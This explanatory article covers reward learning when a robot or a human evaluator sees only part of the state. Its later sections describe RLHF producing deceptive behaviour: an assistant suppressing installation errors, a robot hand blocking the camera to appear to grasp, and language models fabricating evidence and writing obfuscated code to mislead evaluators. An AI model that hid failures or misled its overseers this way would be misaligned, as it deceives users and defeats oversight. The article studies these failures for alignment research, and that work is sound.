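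Suppose an owner wants to teach "fullness" to a robot whose only sensor is the camera that reports steam equally often for full and empty mugs. The owner gives ten traces, each made by slowly pouring out a full mug of coffee. The training loss for a pair of states is −log P(s > s′), which can fall to 0.313 if φ is 1 for the fuller mug and 0 for the emptier one. But the camera's reports are the same at the start and end of a trace, so the network does best by giving every state the same value. Its average loss can't fall below 0.693, the loss from guessing. The result may be worse if the robot also has a camera that shows the owner's arm but not the inside of the mug. The loss will then fall, but only because the network has learned to recognise the angle of the arm during pouring.

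The representation can also lose a fact that a sensor registered. The feature networks take in one state at a time, and RAPL's network takes in one image at a time, so neither retains what the robot saw earlier. RAPL compares whole videos, but its matching ignores the order of the frames. If the robot takes an opaque mug on a fast trip round the kitchen and back, someone might fill the mug just before the trip or just after it. Filmed from the side, the two videos can contain the same frames in a different order, so they get the same score, although the trip with the full mug should earn −20 and the trip with the empty mug 10. The same teaching methods could address this by taking a summary of the robot's history as their input.

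There is no such remedy for the coffee that no sensor detects, but the robot can find out that it has this problem. If a consistent owner's choices look random under every reward the robot can represent, and training on traces for the missing feature leaves the loss at 0.693, the feature probably lies outside what the robot's sensors register. More traces won't help, and the robot should ask the owner what is in the mug.

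## Can the reward be recovered when the robot sees less than the person?

Asking the owner about every mug soon becomes tiresome, and the owner's behaviour already gives part of the answer. Trying to infer a reward from such behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. It gets harder when the robot sees less than the person, but even a robot that sees everything cannot recover all of the reward.

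### What behaviour reveals when nothing is hidden

Suppose a robot can see into every mug and has watched the owner carry thousands of them. The owner is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.1, and so carries full mugs fast with probability 0.08 and empty ones with probability 0.65. The probability for full mugs fits the usual rewards of 4 for carrying a full mug upright and −20 for carrying it fast. It fits rewards of 24 and 0 equally well, because only the difference between the two rewards affects the choice, so the robot can't tell whether the owner also enjoys having a full mug.

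The general form of this ambiguity is potential shaping. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, and change the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

Each step adds Φ for the current state and subtracts the discounted Φ for the next state. The following step adds back what this step subtracted, so over a whole trajectory only Φ for the starting state remains. The owner's actions don't affect that value, so it doesn't change the owner's choices. In the mug example, Φ is 20 for a full mug waiting on the counter and 0 for every other state.

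*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) sets out a theorem that goes back to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021). For fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor, two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping. More demonstrations therefore can't distinguish between such rewards.

Shaping is harmless as long as the robot faces the same choices as the owner in a world that works the same way. This holds even if the robot can't see into the mug, because a full mug adds the same 20 to both ways of carrying it. But shaping can cause harm when the robot has an option that the owner never had. Suppose the robot can fill an empty mug before delivering it, and filling earns nothing in itself. Under the true reward, the robot should deliver the mug empty and fast, which earns 10, because delivering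 it full earns only 4. Under the shaped reward, it expects 24 for a full mug, so it fills every mug first. A correctly shaped reward would subtract 20 for filling, but the robot couldn't learn this penalty because it never saw anyone fill a mug.

Knowing the reward for one action in each state removes the ambiguity. Economists call this action an anchor. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, whose cost was taken as given. In the mug example, it is carrying the mug upright, with a reward fixed at 4. Dividing the logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities by β gives the difference in value between the two actions. For carrying fast compared with carrying upright, the difference is ln(0.083 / 0.917) / 0.1 = −24 when the mug is full and ln(0.646 / 0.354) / 0.1 = 6 when it is empty, so the reward for carrying fast is −20 with a full mug and 10 with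 an empty one. In longer tasks these differences include later rewards, so the robot first has to work out the value of each state from how often the owner chooses the anchor there.

The remaining error comes from sampling and shrinks quickly. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study fully observed tasks in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the error. Their measure of error ignores differences in the weights that behaviour doesn't reveal. The rate also holds when no reward in the robot's model explains the person, but the estimate then approaches the best-fitting wrong reward.

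An owner who never makes a mistake reveals less about their reward than one who sometimes slips. Such an owner always carries a full mug upright, whether carrying it fast would earn 3 or −20. The owner can ignore that difference because they know what is in the mug, but it matters to a robot that can't see inside. If the robot believes there is a 0.5 probability that the mug is full, carrying it upright is worth 4, while carrying it fast is worth 6.5 if a full mug earns 3 and −5 if it earns −20. The robot should therefore carry the mug fast in the first case and upright in the second. So a robot with a worse view than the owner needs to know things about the owner's reward that the owner's behaviour may never show.

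### When only the person knows what is in the mug

Now suppose the robot can't see what is in the mugs, and the owner never makes a mistake. Half the mugs are full. The owner carries the full ones upright and the empty ones fast, and earns an average reward of 7. The robot sees the same opaque mug every time, and sees the owner carry it fast half the time.

If the robot fits the Boltzmann model to these scenes, it gives both actions the same value and concludes that the owner doesn't care how it carries the mug. If it copies the owner's mix of the two actions, it carries half the full mugs fast. Its reward then averages −8 on full mugs and 7 on empty ones, or −0.5 overall, whereas always carrying the mug upright would average 4.

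The robot can do better if its model includes the mug's contents as a variable that the owner sees but the robot doesn't. The owner's action then becomes evidence about the contents. If the robot knows that this owner minds spills and never slips, it can infer that a mug the owner carries slowly is full. If the owner hands over the mug halfway, the robot can keep carrying it at the same speed and earn the same reward as the owner, 7. This method fails if the robot copies what the owner does on average instead of what the owner does with this mug.

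The robot needs to know the reward to infer a mug's contents from the owner's action, and it needs to know the contents to infer the reward. An owner who liked spills and carried only the full mugs fast would produce the same even split. The owner with β = 0.1 poses the same problem. This owner carries 36% of all mugs fast, which is what the robot would see if the probability of carrying a mug fast were 0.08 for full mugs and 0.65 for empty ones, the reverse, or 0.36 for both.

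Even a noisy sensor can settle this. With the steam camera from the earlier examples, the robot's belief that the mug is full is 0.857 after "steam" and 0.308 after "no steam". It sees the owner carry the mug fast on 16.4% of trips after "steam" and on 47.3% after "no steam". Let p and q be the probabilities that the owner carries a full mug and an empty mug fast:

0.857p + 0.143q = 0.164

0.308p + 0.692q = 0.473

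The only solution is p = 0.083 and q = 0.646, and the anchor then gives the correct rewards of −20 and 10. The robot recovers the reward without being certain what was in any mug, but it must know the camera's error rates, and the owner's choice must depend on the contents and not on the steam itself. If the camera reports steam equally often in both states, both equations become 0.5p + 0.5q = 0.364, and no number of demonstrations can separate p from q.

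Without a useful sensor, the robot has to act on a set of possible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the behaviour whose worst-case loss over the set is smallest.

Suppose again that the owner never errs, and that carrying fast earns between −20 and 10 whatever is in the mug. The even split shows only that carrying fast is at least as good as carrying upright for one kind of mug and no better for the other, so the average reward for carrying fast could be anything from −8 to 7. Compared with the best a robot could do without seeing the contents, always carrying upright loses at most 3 and always carrying fast loses at most 12. Carrying one mug in five fast, chosen at random, and the rest upright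 reduces the worst loss to 2.4.

The robot can use that number to judge how much it risks by not asking. The behaviour itself is less appealing, because the method ignores how likely each reward is and so gives an owner who likes spills as much weight as one who hates them.

### Three differences in what the robot and the person see

Hidden contents are less of a problem when the owner can't see them either. Choi and Kim extended inverse reinforcement learning to partially observable environments in 2011. If the owner and the robot have the same partial view, the owner acts on a belief that the robot can also compute. Beliefs can then replace states, and the results about shaping and anchors apply to them.

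A robot that wrongly assumes the person shares its view infers a biased reward. Suppose the owner with β = 0.1 knows what is in each mug, but the robot assumes that the owner relies on the steam camera as well. The owner carries the mug fast 16.4% of the time after "steam", so the robot infers that carrying fast is worth −12.3 at a belief of 0.857 that the mug is full. From the 47.3% after "no steam", it infers a value of 2.9 at a belief of 0.308. The rewards that fit both values are −16.3 for a full mug and 11.4 for an empty one. The robot will then carry the mug fast at any belief below 0.27, although the correct threshold is 0.2. More demonstrations make the inferred rewards more precise but do not remove the bias.

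*Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) addresses the case where the expert has more information than the robot. Along with the demonstrations, its method gives the robot a task specification that describes which behaviours are acceptable. A rule for the mug might allow spills on at most one trip in twenty, which rules out carrying it fast whenever the robot's belief that it is full exceeds 0.05. The robot that copied the owner's mixture would then carry every mug upright and earn 4 instead of −0.5. The paper claims only that specifications partly make up for the missing information. In the mug example, whoever writes the rule has to know that spills matter, and the robot still can't tell which mugs are empty.

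Sometimes the robot can't see the person for part of the demonstration. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a 2014 method by Bogert and Doshi that handles this by averaging the reward features over only the visible states.

A robot that leaves steps out has to account for which ones it misses. Suppose it can see into mugs and sees every fast trip, but misses half the upright ones because the owner takes those behind a cupboard. If it counts only the trips it sees, the odds of carrying fast appear twice as high as they are. This adds ln 2 / 0.1 = 6.9 to its estimates, giving −13.1 for a full mug and 16.9 for an empty one.

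Bogert and colleagues later kept the hidden steps and used expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing data from the current model and refitting the model to the completed data. In the mug example, the robot can infer the hidden steps exactly. If a mug was on the counter and is now on the table, and the robot saw no fast trip, the owner must have carried it upright.

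### Preferences and estimated beliefs

So far the robot has known how often full and empty mugs steam. Zolnouri and Cayci study a robot that has to estimate such probabilities and learns the reward from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. It first learns a POMDP from recorded observations and actions. For each trajectory in a pair, it then computes a belief at every step, averages the reward features over that belief, and sums these averages across the steps. Finally, it fits the reward to the comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model for two options.

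The guarantee depends on the mixing condition described earlier, (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1, which requires enough overlap between states. When it holds, the expected belief error is at most the error that the wrong model introduces in one step, divided by 1 minus this product. In the four-state example, κ_P is 0.71 and κ_Φ is 0.32, so the product is 0.88 and the limit on the expected error is about eight times the one-step error. An older condition, (1 − κ_P)(2 − κ_Φ) < 1, ensures that a robot forgets a wrong starting belief. The new condition is stricter because a wrong model adds more error at every step.

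A mug that nobody fills or empties fails the older condition too, with a product of 1.5. In a busy office where the contents change between looks with probability 0.4, κ_P rises to 0.8 and the stricter product falls from 2.5 to 0.5. A worse camera makes the condition easier to meet. If the camera reports steam equally often in both states, κ_Φ is 1 and the product falls to 0.2. The robot's belief then stays close to the belief a perfect model would give, but only because neither belief gains any information from the camera. The condition limits the error from using a wrong model but doesn't measure how much the robot knows about the mug.

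The theorem splits the bound on the error in the learned reward into three terms:

| Term | Where it comes from | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | a limited number of comparisons | more comparisons, in proportion to 1/√N |
| Model mismatch | beliefs computed with the wrong model | a better model |
| Regularisation | a constant ζ that keeps the analysis valid when the comparisons hardly vary in some features | a smaller ζ, which increases the mismatch term |

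Zolnouri and Cayci choose ζ roughly in proportion to the belief error. The last two terms then shrink with the square root of that error, so the robot has to cut the error to a quarter to halve them. If the average belief error is ε, the sampling term falls to the size of the other two after on the order of 1/ε comparisons, and further comparisons help less and less.

The experiments test the stages separately on randomly generated problems, without robots or people. In problems with 20 states, the gap between the beliefs produced by the true model and those produced by the wrong one rose at first and then levelled off, and its size was roughly proportional to the error in the model. A second experiment used 80,000 trajectories of 200 steps, more than most households would produce, to learn the model. Learning started close to the truth, on five problems selected to satisfy the theory's conditions.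 Twenty rounds reduced the error to 42% of its starting value, compared with 29% for a reference calculation that approximates unlimited data.

The third experiment skipped the belief update and disturbed the beliefs by a set amount, from 0.05 to 0.30. The error in the reward fell as the number of comparisons rose from 10 to 50,000, and it was generally larger when the beliefs were worse. But part of the effect of worse beliefs comes from the measure of error, which includes ζ. Because ζ is 7.4 times as large at a belief error of 0.30 as at 0.05, the same mistake in the reward can come out up to 2.7 times as large. On the ordinary measure of distance, which the paper also reports, worse beliefs still tended to increase the error, but the curves sometimes crossed.

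The bound is very loose. At the smallest belief error in the experiment, the mismatch and regularisation terms add up to about 8, but no estimate could be more than 4 away from the true reward on the same measure. The theorem is therefore better evidence of which errors matter than of how large they will be.

The theorem also doesn't cover a person who knows more than the robot, because it assumes that preferences follow the beliefs a correct model would compute from the robot's own observations. If the person knows what is in the mug and compares a fast delivery with an upright one, the robot still arrives at −16.3 and 11.4, even with perfect beliefs. None of the three terms includes this error.

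### When the missing fact lies in the past

In some cases the robot observed the missing fact earlier. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) studies an agent whose reward depends on the stage it has reached in a task. The learner sees the state of the world and a label for each state, such as the name of a room, but not the stage or the reward. A reward machine represents the stages as a small set of nodes. Each label moves the machine to a node, possibly the same one, and produces a reward. For a patrol through rooms A, B, C and D in order, the machine has four nodes, one for each room that could come next.

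The method looks for changes in behaviour that the current state can't explain. If the agent acts differently in the same state after two different sequences of labels, the sequences must lead to different nodes. The method turns each such pair into a constraint for a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. The method starts with one node and adds more until a machine fits the constraints, then finds the rewards by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

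The same reasoning would help a robot whose owner carries a mug upright after pouring coffee into it and carries it quickly otherwise. The robot can work out from the sequence of labels that the pouring matters.

Shehab and colleagues prove that their method finds a machine that predicts the same behaviour if the label sequences are long enough. A sufficient length is the number of states times the square of the maximum number of nodes. For the patrol, with 16 states and four nodes, this is 256, but sequences of six labels were enough. The solver found six machines, which differed only in the names of their nodes.

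In another of their examples, the agent has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. Success earns a reward of 1 at every later step. Passing through the forbidden arrangement earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, the agent's actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random, and success looks the same as failure. More than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes fit the behaviour.

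These results assume that the learner knows the agent's exact action probabilities. With a limited number of demonstrations, the observed frequencies will nearly always differ a little, and a robot that treated every difference as real would add nodes that don't exist. The method also can't help if the owner poured the coffee before the robot came into the kitchen, because the same sequence of labels then precedes both ways of carrying the mug.

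### What more data can repair

More demonstrations can make up for a weak sensor by reducing sampling error, but the robot may need many more of them. The steam camera allows the robot to recover the reward because the share of mugs the owner carries fast differs by 31 percentage points between "steam" and "no steam". If the camera reported steam for 36% of full mugs and 34% of empty ones, the difference would be 1.2 points, and the robot would need several hundred times as many demonstrations for the same precision. If it reported steam for 35% of both, more demonstrations would not help, and the robot would need another sensor or an answer from the owner.

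More data of the same kind can't correct a false assumption about what the owner sees, so the robot has to change its model. More preferences also can't correct the belief errors of a fixed POMDP, but more recordings of mugs might, if they improve the estimates of how often each kind steams.

While the robot is learning the reward, it can ask questions instead of using a sensor. It can ask whether the owner would carry a full mug fast, and how much worse a spill is than a slow delivery, without knowing what is in any particular mug. But it can't learn from the answers what is in the next mug, so it still has to weigh that mug or carry it upright.

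## Can the reward be recovered when the person sees less than the robot?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers hadn't designed it to trick anyone, but people preferred clips that looked like grasping, and blocking the view was one way to produce them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

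Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers now also use to train chatbots, fits a reward to people's comparisons using the Boltzmann model, then trains the agent to maximise that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out what RLHF produces when the agent sees the whole state and the evaluator doesn't.

### Training on how good behaviour looks

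If the evaluator sees everything, comparisons reveal almost all that matters. The probability of preferring trajectory τ to trajectory τ′ is

P(τ over τ′) = σ(β(G(τ) − G(τ′))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

and G is the return. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so with unlimited comparisons the robot can work backwards, as it did from the owner's own choices. All the differences together give every return up to a constant added to all of them. The rewards of single steps can still vary by potential shaping, but the best policy depends only on the returns.

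Now suppose the evaluator observes only O(τ), the visible part of the trajectory. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator forms a belief B(τ′ | O(τ)) about which trajectory happened, and judges by the expected return under that belief:

G_obs(τ) = Σ_τ′ B(τ′ | O(τ)) G(τ′)

Standard RLHF treats the comparisons as if the evaluator had seen τ itself. If the observations are deterministic, so that a given trajectory always looks the same to the evaluator, RLHF therefore learns G_obs instead of G. The trained policy maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs, which measures how good the behaviour looks. The true objective, J, is the average of G.

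Suppose the robot can sense whether a mug is full, while its owner, watching from across the room, can't see into the mugs and never sees spilled coffee. Half the mugs are full, but the owner believes that each one is full with probability b, regardless of how the robot carries it. The owner then expects a fast delivery to have a value of 10 − 30b.

| The robot's policy | True average return (J) | How it looks (J_obs) at b = 0.5 | How it looks (J_obs) at b = 0.1 |
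|---|---|---|---|
| Upright if full, fast if empty | 7 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| Always upright | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Always fast | −5 | −5 | 7 |
| Fast if full, upright if empty | −8 | −0.5 | 5.5 |

RLHF produces a robot that carries every mug upright if b is above 0.2, and one that carries every mug fast if b is below 0.2. Whatever the value of b, the best policy looks exactly as good as the worst one and never looks best.

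The owner can't fix this by voting differently, because any score they give a fast delivery applies to both full and empty mugs. No score makes the robot prefer "fast" only for empty mugs. Lang and colleagues give a similar example, in which every possible pattern of votes leads to a suboptimal policy.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A trajectory's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, max(0, G_obs − G). Its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse than it is, max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues average both errors over a policy's trajectories and use them to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy, which here is the best one:

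- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs than the reference.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J than the reference.

Deceptive inflation can occur without any intention to deceive, as long as false beliefs arise systematically because they raise the score. Overjustification needs more explanation, since correcting an underestimate is normally good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor and uses all of it to describe last week's work. The advisor ends up better informed, but there is no time left to discuss what to do next.

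The mug example shows both. At b = 0.1, the robot that always carries mugs fast looks worth 7 on every trip. Carrying a full mug fast is really worth −20, so this policy has an average overestimation error of 27 / 2 = 13.5, while the best policy has none. Its J_obs is also higher, at 7 against 5.5, so this is deceptive inflation. At b = 0.5, the best policy has an average underestimation error of 7.5, because fast trips with empty mugs look worth −5 but are worth 10. Always carrying mugs upright removes that error but lowers the return from 7 to 4, so it meets the definition of overjustification. The name is imprecise, because the robot avoids behaviour that the owner would misjudge rather than justifying anything.

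Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur under three conditions:

1. The observations are deterministic.
2. The learned policy maximises J_obs but not J.
3. The reference policy maximises J but not J_obs.

The proof is short. For every trajectory, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

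average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J

The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the reference, so its right-hand side is larger. Its left-hand side must then be larger too, which requires higher overestimation or lower underestimation. Higher overestimation together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation together with the lower J is overjustification.

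The theorem shows that when the true return falls, the evaluator's misjudgement must shift in the policy's favour by at least as much. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't establish how far the true return falls. The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

Neither error is harmful on its own. Lang and colleagues construct cases where the learned policy is optimal even though it looks better than it is, and others where it is suboptimal even though it looks worse than it is. In another of their examples, some episodes start in a bad state, and the agent misleads the evaluator about this even though it didn't cause it. The agent goes directly to the end, skipping a rewarding state, because the direct route leaves the evaluator unsure where the episode began.

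### Hiding an error message

The main example is a software assistant. It installs graphics drivers, for a reward of 1, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The user sees only a log. The assistant can run the installation normally or with a suffix that suppresses error messages. Hiding a failure this way subtracts a further r, because the user dislikes hidden failures.

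A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers, namely a success message for the drivers and nothing else. Let p_H be the user's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see this log. The log then looks worth

p_H(−4 − r) + (1 − p_H) × 1 = 1 − p_H(5 + r)

An openly reported failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so hiding a failure looks better than reporting it whenever p_H is below 5 / (5 + r). With r = 1, the threshold is 0.83. A user who is 80% sure that such a log conceals a failure therefore still rewards the assistant for concealing one, because the user sees a 20% chance of a harmless explanation, whereas an error message would make the failure certain.

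The table gives the returns for two cases, both with r = 1. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and the user's suspicion is 0.5. In the second, it installs successfully one time in ten and the suspicion is 0.9.

| After installing the drivers | True return, first case | How it looks, first case | True return, second case | How it looks, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
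| Install CUDA with a normal log | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF selects the assistant that hides errors, which is called deceptive inflation. In the second, the user is suspicious enough that hiding errors is unattractive, but stopping now looks terrible too, because it leaves the log that the user has learned to distrust. The assistant therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding a failure. This is called overjustification, and it loses 3.5 in reward, compared with 0.5 for the deception in the first case.

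More suspicion therefore does not always solve the problem. If the chance of success is above one third, attempting the installation is worthwhile, and enough suspicion leads RLHF to the best policy. If the chance is below one third but above zero, stopping is best, and no level of suspicion leads RLHF to stop. Lang and colleagues also trained agents at many values of r and p_H, with a success rate of one half, and the agents switched from hiding errors to using normal logs exactly where the formula predicts.

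In a second example, revealing information lowers the reward. The assistant has installed Python and can either stop or try to install NumPy, a numerical library, which succeeds half the time. Compared with stopping, success adds 5 to the reward and failure subtracts 1. The normal installation logs only errors, so a success leaves the same log as stopping. A verbose installation also logs success, but the long log annoys the user, which reduces the reward for a success by 1. The normal installation is best, adding 2 on average compared with 1.5 for the verbose one.

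If the user reads the short log as a success with probability 0.9, stopping looks worth 4.5, so the assistant stops and gets credit for an installation it never attempted. If the user reads it as a success with probability 0.1, stopping looks worth 0.5 and the normal installation −0.25, so the assistant chooses the verbose installation. The assistant's choice changes at a probability of 0.3. In this example, the assistant doesn't choose the normal installation whether the user is too trusting or too sceptical.

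### If the robot knows what the person believes

Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it uses the wrong model of the evaluator. Suppose instead that the robot knows the evaluator's belief B exactly and accounts for it. B is a matrix with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Multiplying it by the list of returns G gives the return the evaluator expects given each observation. The robot can learn BG up to a constant by inverting σ as before.

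Another return function G̃ produces the same feedback if BG̃ differs from BG only by a constant. Every row of B adds up to 1, so adding a constant c to all returns adds c to all expected returns. Such a G̃ therefore differs from G by a constant plus a function that B averages to zero for every observation. The set of these functions is called the kernel of B, or ker B.

The return also has to be a discounted sum of rewards on states. If the matrix Γ turns a list of rewards into a list of returns, every possible return function lies in im Γ, the image of Γ. Lang and colleagues therefore prove that G̃ fits all of the person's feedback exactly when

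G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in both ker B and im Γ

The ambiguity is the set of changes to the return function that leave all of the person's feedback unchanged, and it equals the overlap of ker B and im Γ. If the ambiguity contains only zero, unlimited comparisons identify the return up to a constant. Otherwise, no learning algorithm can find the true return without further assumptions.

The owner across the room with b = 0.5 can't tell a full mug from an empty one and considers them equally likely. Feedback on fast deliveries therefore determines only the average of the returns for the two mugs, (−20 + 10) / 2 = −5. Adding any amount to one return and subtracting it from the other leaves this average unchanged. Because each delivery is a single step, requiring returns to be sums of rewards doesn't rule out any of these changes.

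Returns of 10 for a full mug and −20 for an empty one fit the feedback as well as the true returns do. If the robot chose these returns, and knew that carrying upright earns 4 in either case, it would carry only the full mugs fast and earn −8. Standard RLHF, which does not account for the person's limited view, would earn 4. A correct model of the person can thus lead to worse behaviour than a wrong one, and Lang and colleagues give another example of this.

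A noisy observation of the contents would remove the ambiguity. Suppose the owner sees steam as often as the robot's steam camera did, and so has the same beliefs, 0.857 after steam and 0.308 without it. The owner then values a fast delivery at −15.7 after steam and 0.8 without it, and the robot can recover −20 and 10 from these two values. Lang and colleagues prove that if the observations are only noisy in this sense, and the evaluator is a Bayesian who rules nothing out in advance, comparisons determine the return even when the robot doesn't know what the evaluator saw.

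In longer tasks, the restriction to sums of rewards can also help. The short log in the NumPy example could mean that the assistant stopped or that it quietly succeeded, and feedback on that log determines only a weighted average of the two returns. But the user also compares logs that have only one explanation. Trying to install NumPy without Python always fails, so comparing that log with an empty one gives the penalty for a failure. Adding this penalty back to the return for installing Python and then failing gives the return for installing Python alone. The weighted average then gives the return for a quiet success.

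This method fails for CUDA. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, and no other log distinguishes the two cases. A return function can give any reward, however high, to success with suppressed errors, as long as it lowers the reward for ordinary success to match.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction in simulation, with an artificial evaluator whose beliefs the learner knew exactly and with r = 1 throughout.

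| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's reading of the short log | Standard RLHF chooses | Return lost | RLHF that models the evaluator chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | hidden failure, 0.5 | hide errors | 0.5 | hide errors |
| CUDA | 0.1 | hidden failure, 0.9 | install with a normal log | 3.5 | stop (best) |
| NumPy | 0.5 | quiet success, 0.9 | stop | 2 | install normally (best) |
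| NumPy | 0.5 | quiet success, 0.1 | install with a verbose log | 0.5 | install normally (best) |

Modelling the evaluator produced the best policy in three of the four comparisons. Lang and colleagues attribute the failure in the first row to the remaining ambiguity. The second row has the same ambiguity, and they attribute the success there to luck. So the support for the theory comes from the two NumPy results, which show that the correction works if the ambiguity is zero and the robot knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly.

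Nobody knows a real person's beliefs exactly, but the inferred return can still be close to correct. If the ambiguity is zero and the assumed matrix is off by a small enough amount ρ, the error in the inferred return is at most proportional to ρ. However, the constant of proportionality becomes very large when B is close to leaving an ambiguity.

With the steam, a robot that puts the owner's belief at 0.867 when it is 0.857 infers returns of −19.6 and 9.8, which is close enough. If the owner has only a faint hint, with beliefs of 0.51 and 0.49, and the robot takes the first to be 0.52, the same size of error leads it to infer −14.9 and 5.1. An approximate model of the evaluator's beliefs is therefore not much use unless the evaluator sees enough to tell the cases apart fairly well.

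### Wouldn't a sensible evaluator see through this?

In all these examples, the evaluator's beliefs stay the same while the robot's behaviour changes. But a reasonable person might notice that the assistant's logs have become suspiciously clean and give the assistant a lower score. Lang and colleagues accept this in an ideal case, proving that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the agent's policy and how the environment works, and updates by Bayes' rule. An owner who knows that the robot carries every mug fast, and that half are full, scores each delivery at −5, which is the true average. If the robot carries only the empty mugs fast, and the owner knows this, the owner scores fast deliveries at 10 and upright ones at 4, for an average of 7.

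Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. An evaluator who knew the policy this well could work out its expected return without watching it.

Even with such an evaluator, RLHF would have another problem, because the result concerns the average score of a whole policy, while RLHF learns from judgements of single trajectories and then changes the policy. Suppose that, while the robot is collecting feedback, one in twenty of the mugs it carries fast is full. The ideal evaluator correctly scores a fast delivery at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. RLHF applies that score to every fast delivery, including those of full mugs, and produces a robot that carries everything fast and earns −5. The evaluator, knowing the new policy, then scores fast deliveries at −5, so another round of training produces a robot that carries everything upright. The evaluator was right on average both times,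 but training never reached the policy that earns 7. To use what this evaluator knows, the designers would have to ask for comparisons of whole policies.

### Experiments with real evaluators

Real evaluators are far from this ideal. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how well people judged a language model's outputs before and after ordinary RLHF, using two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the second, the model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. Each question-answering model was trained on either a general reward learned from public votes on chatbot answers or a specific one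 learned from judgements of this task.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved, and with the specific reward, evaluators did worse than a coin toss. This is deceptive inflation, because when outputs are either right or wrong, the overestimation error is the share of outputs that are wrong but approved.

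The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the few tests evaluators tried. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse, depending on the setting, so a few gullible participants don't explain it either. When Wen and colleagues trained on the correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

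The match with the theory isn't exact. These evaluators had the whole passage or program in front of them but lacked the time to go through it, whereas the owner across the room couldn't see what was in the mug even with unlimited time. The programming reward was also a stand-in for human judgement, and it counted a program as correct if it passed the two simplest tests. Its correlation with the evaluators' judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. Both models had only seven billion parameters and are old by now, so we can infer little about current systems from the exact percentages.

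Some later work changes when or how the evaluator judges. *RLHS* (2025) has evaluators judge after seeing a simulation of what happens next. Its human study, set in an online marketplace, tests whether models trained on partial hindsight are more truthful and more useful to the buyer than models trained on immediate feedback. Evaluators can only see consequences that the simulation includes. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that beliefs specified by hand don't carry over to open-ended tasks, and train a second model to look for deception in the full record of what the agent did.

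*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) questions whether evaluators have stable preferences to recover. People compared pieces of text, and the experimenter secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants missed 91% of the swaps. Fifteen language models acting as judges did better only while their earlier reasoning was in view. Once Wu removed it, they missed more than half of the swaps. A better view wouldn't solve this problem, since the participants could already see everything they were judging.

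Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Halving the reward signal required corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels, but this hardly changed the models' accuracy on pairs of answers, so relying on that accuracy, as developers usually do, would not have revealed the problem.

The robot-hand case suggests a more direct fix. If an evaluator approves a clip because they believe the hand grasped the ball, the approval is good evidence that they want the ball grasped. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes attributing the approval to the grasp they believed they saw.

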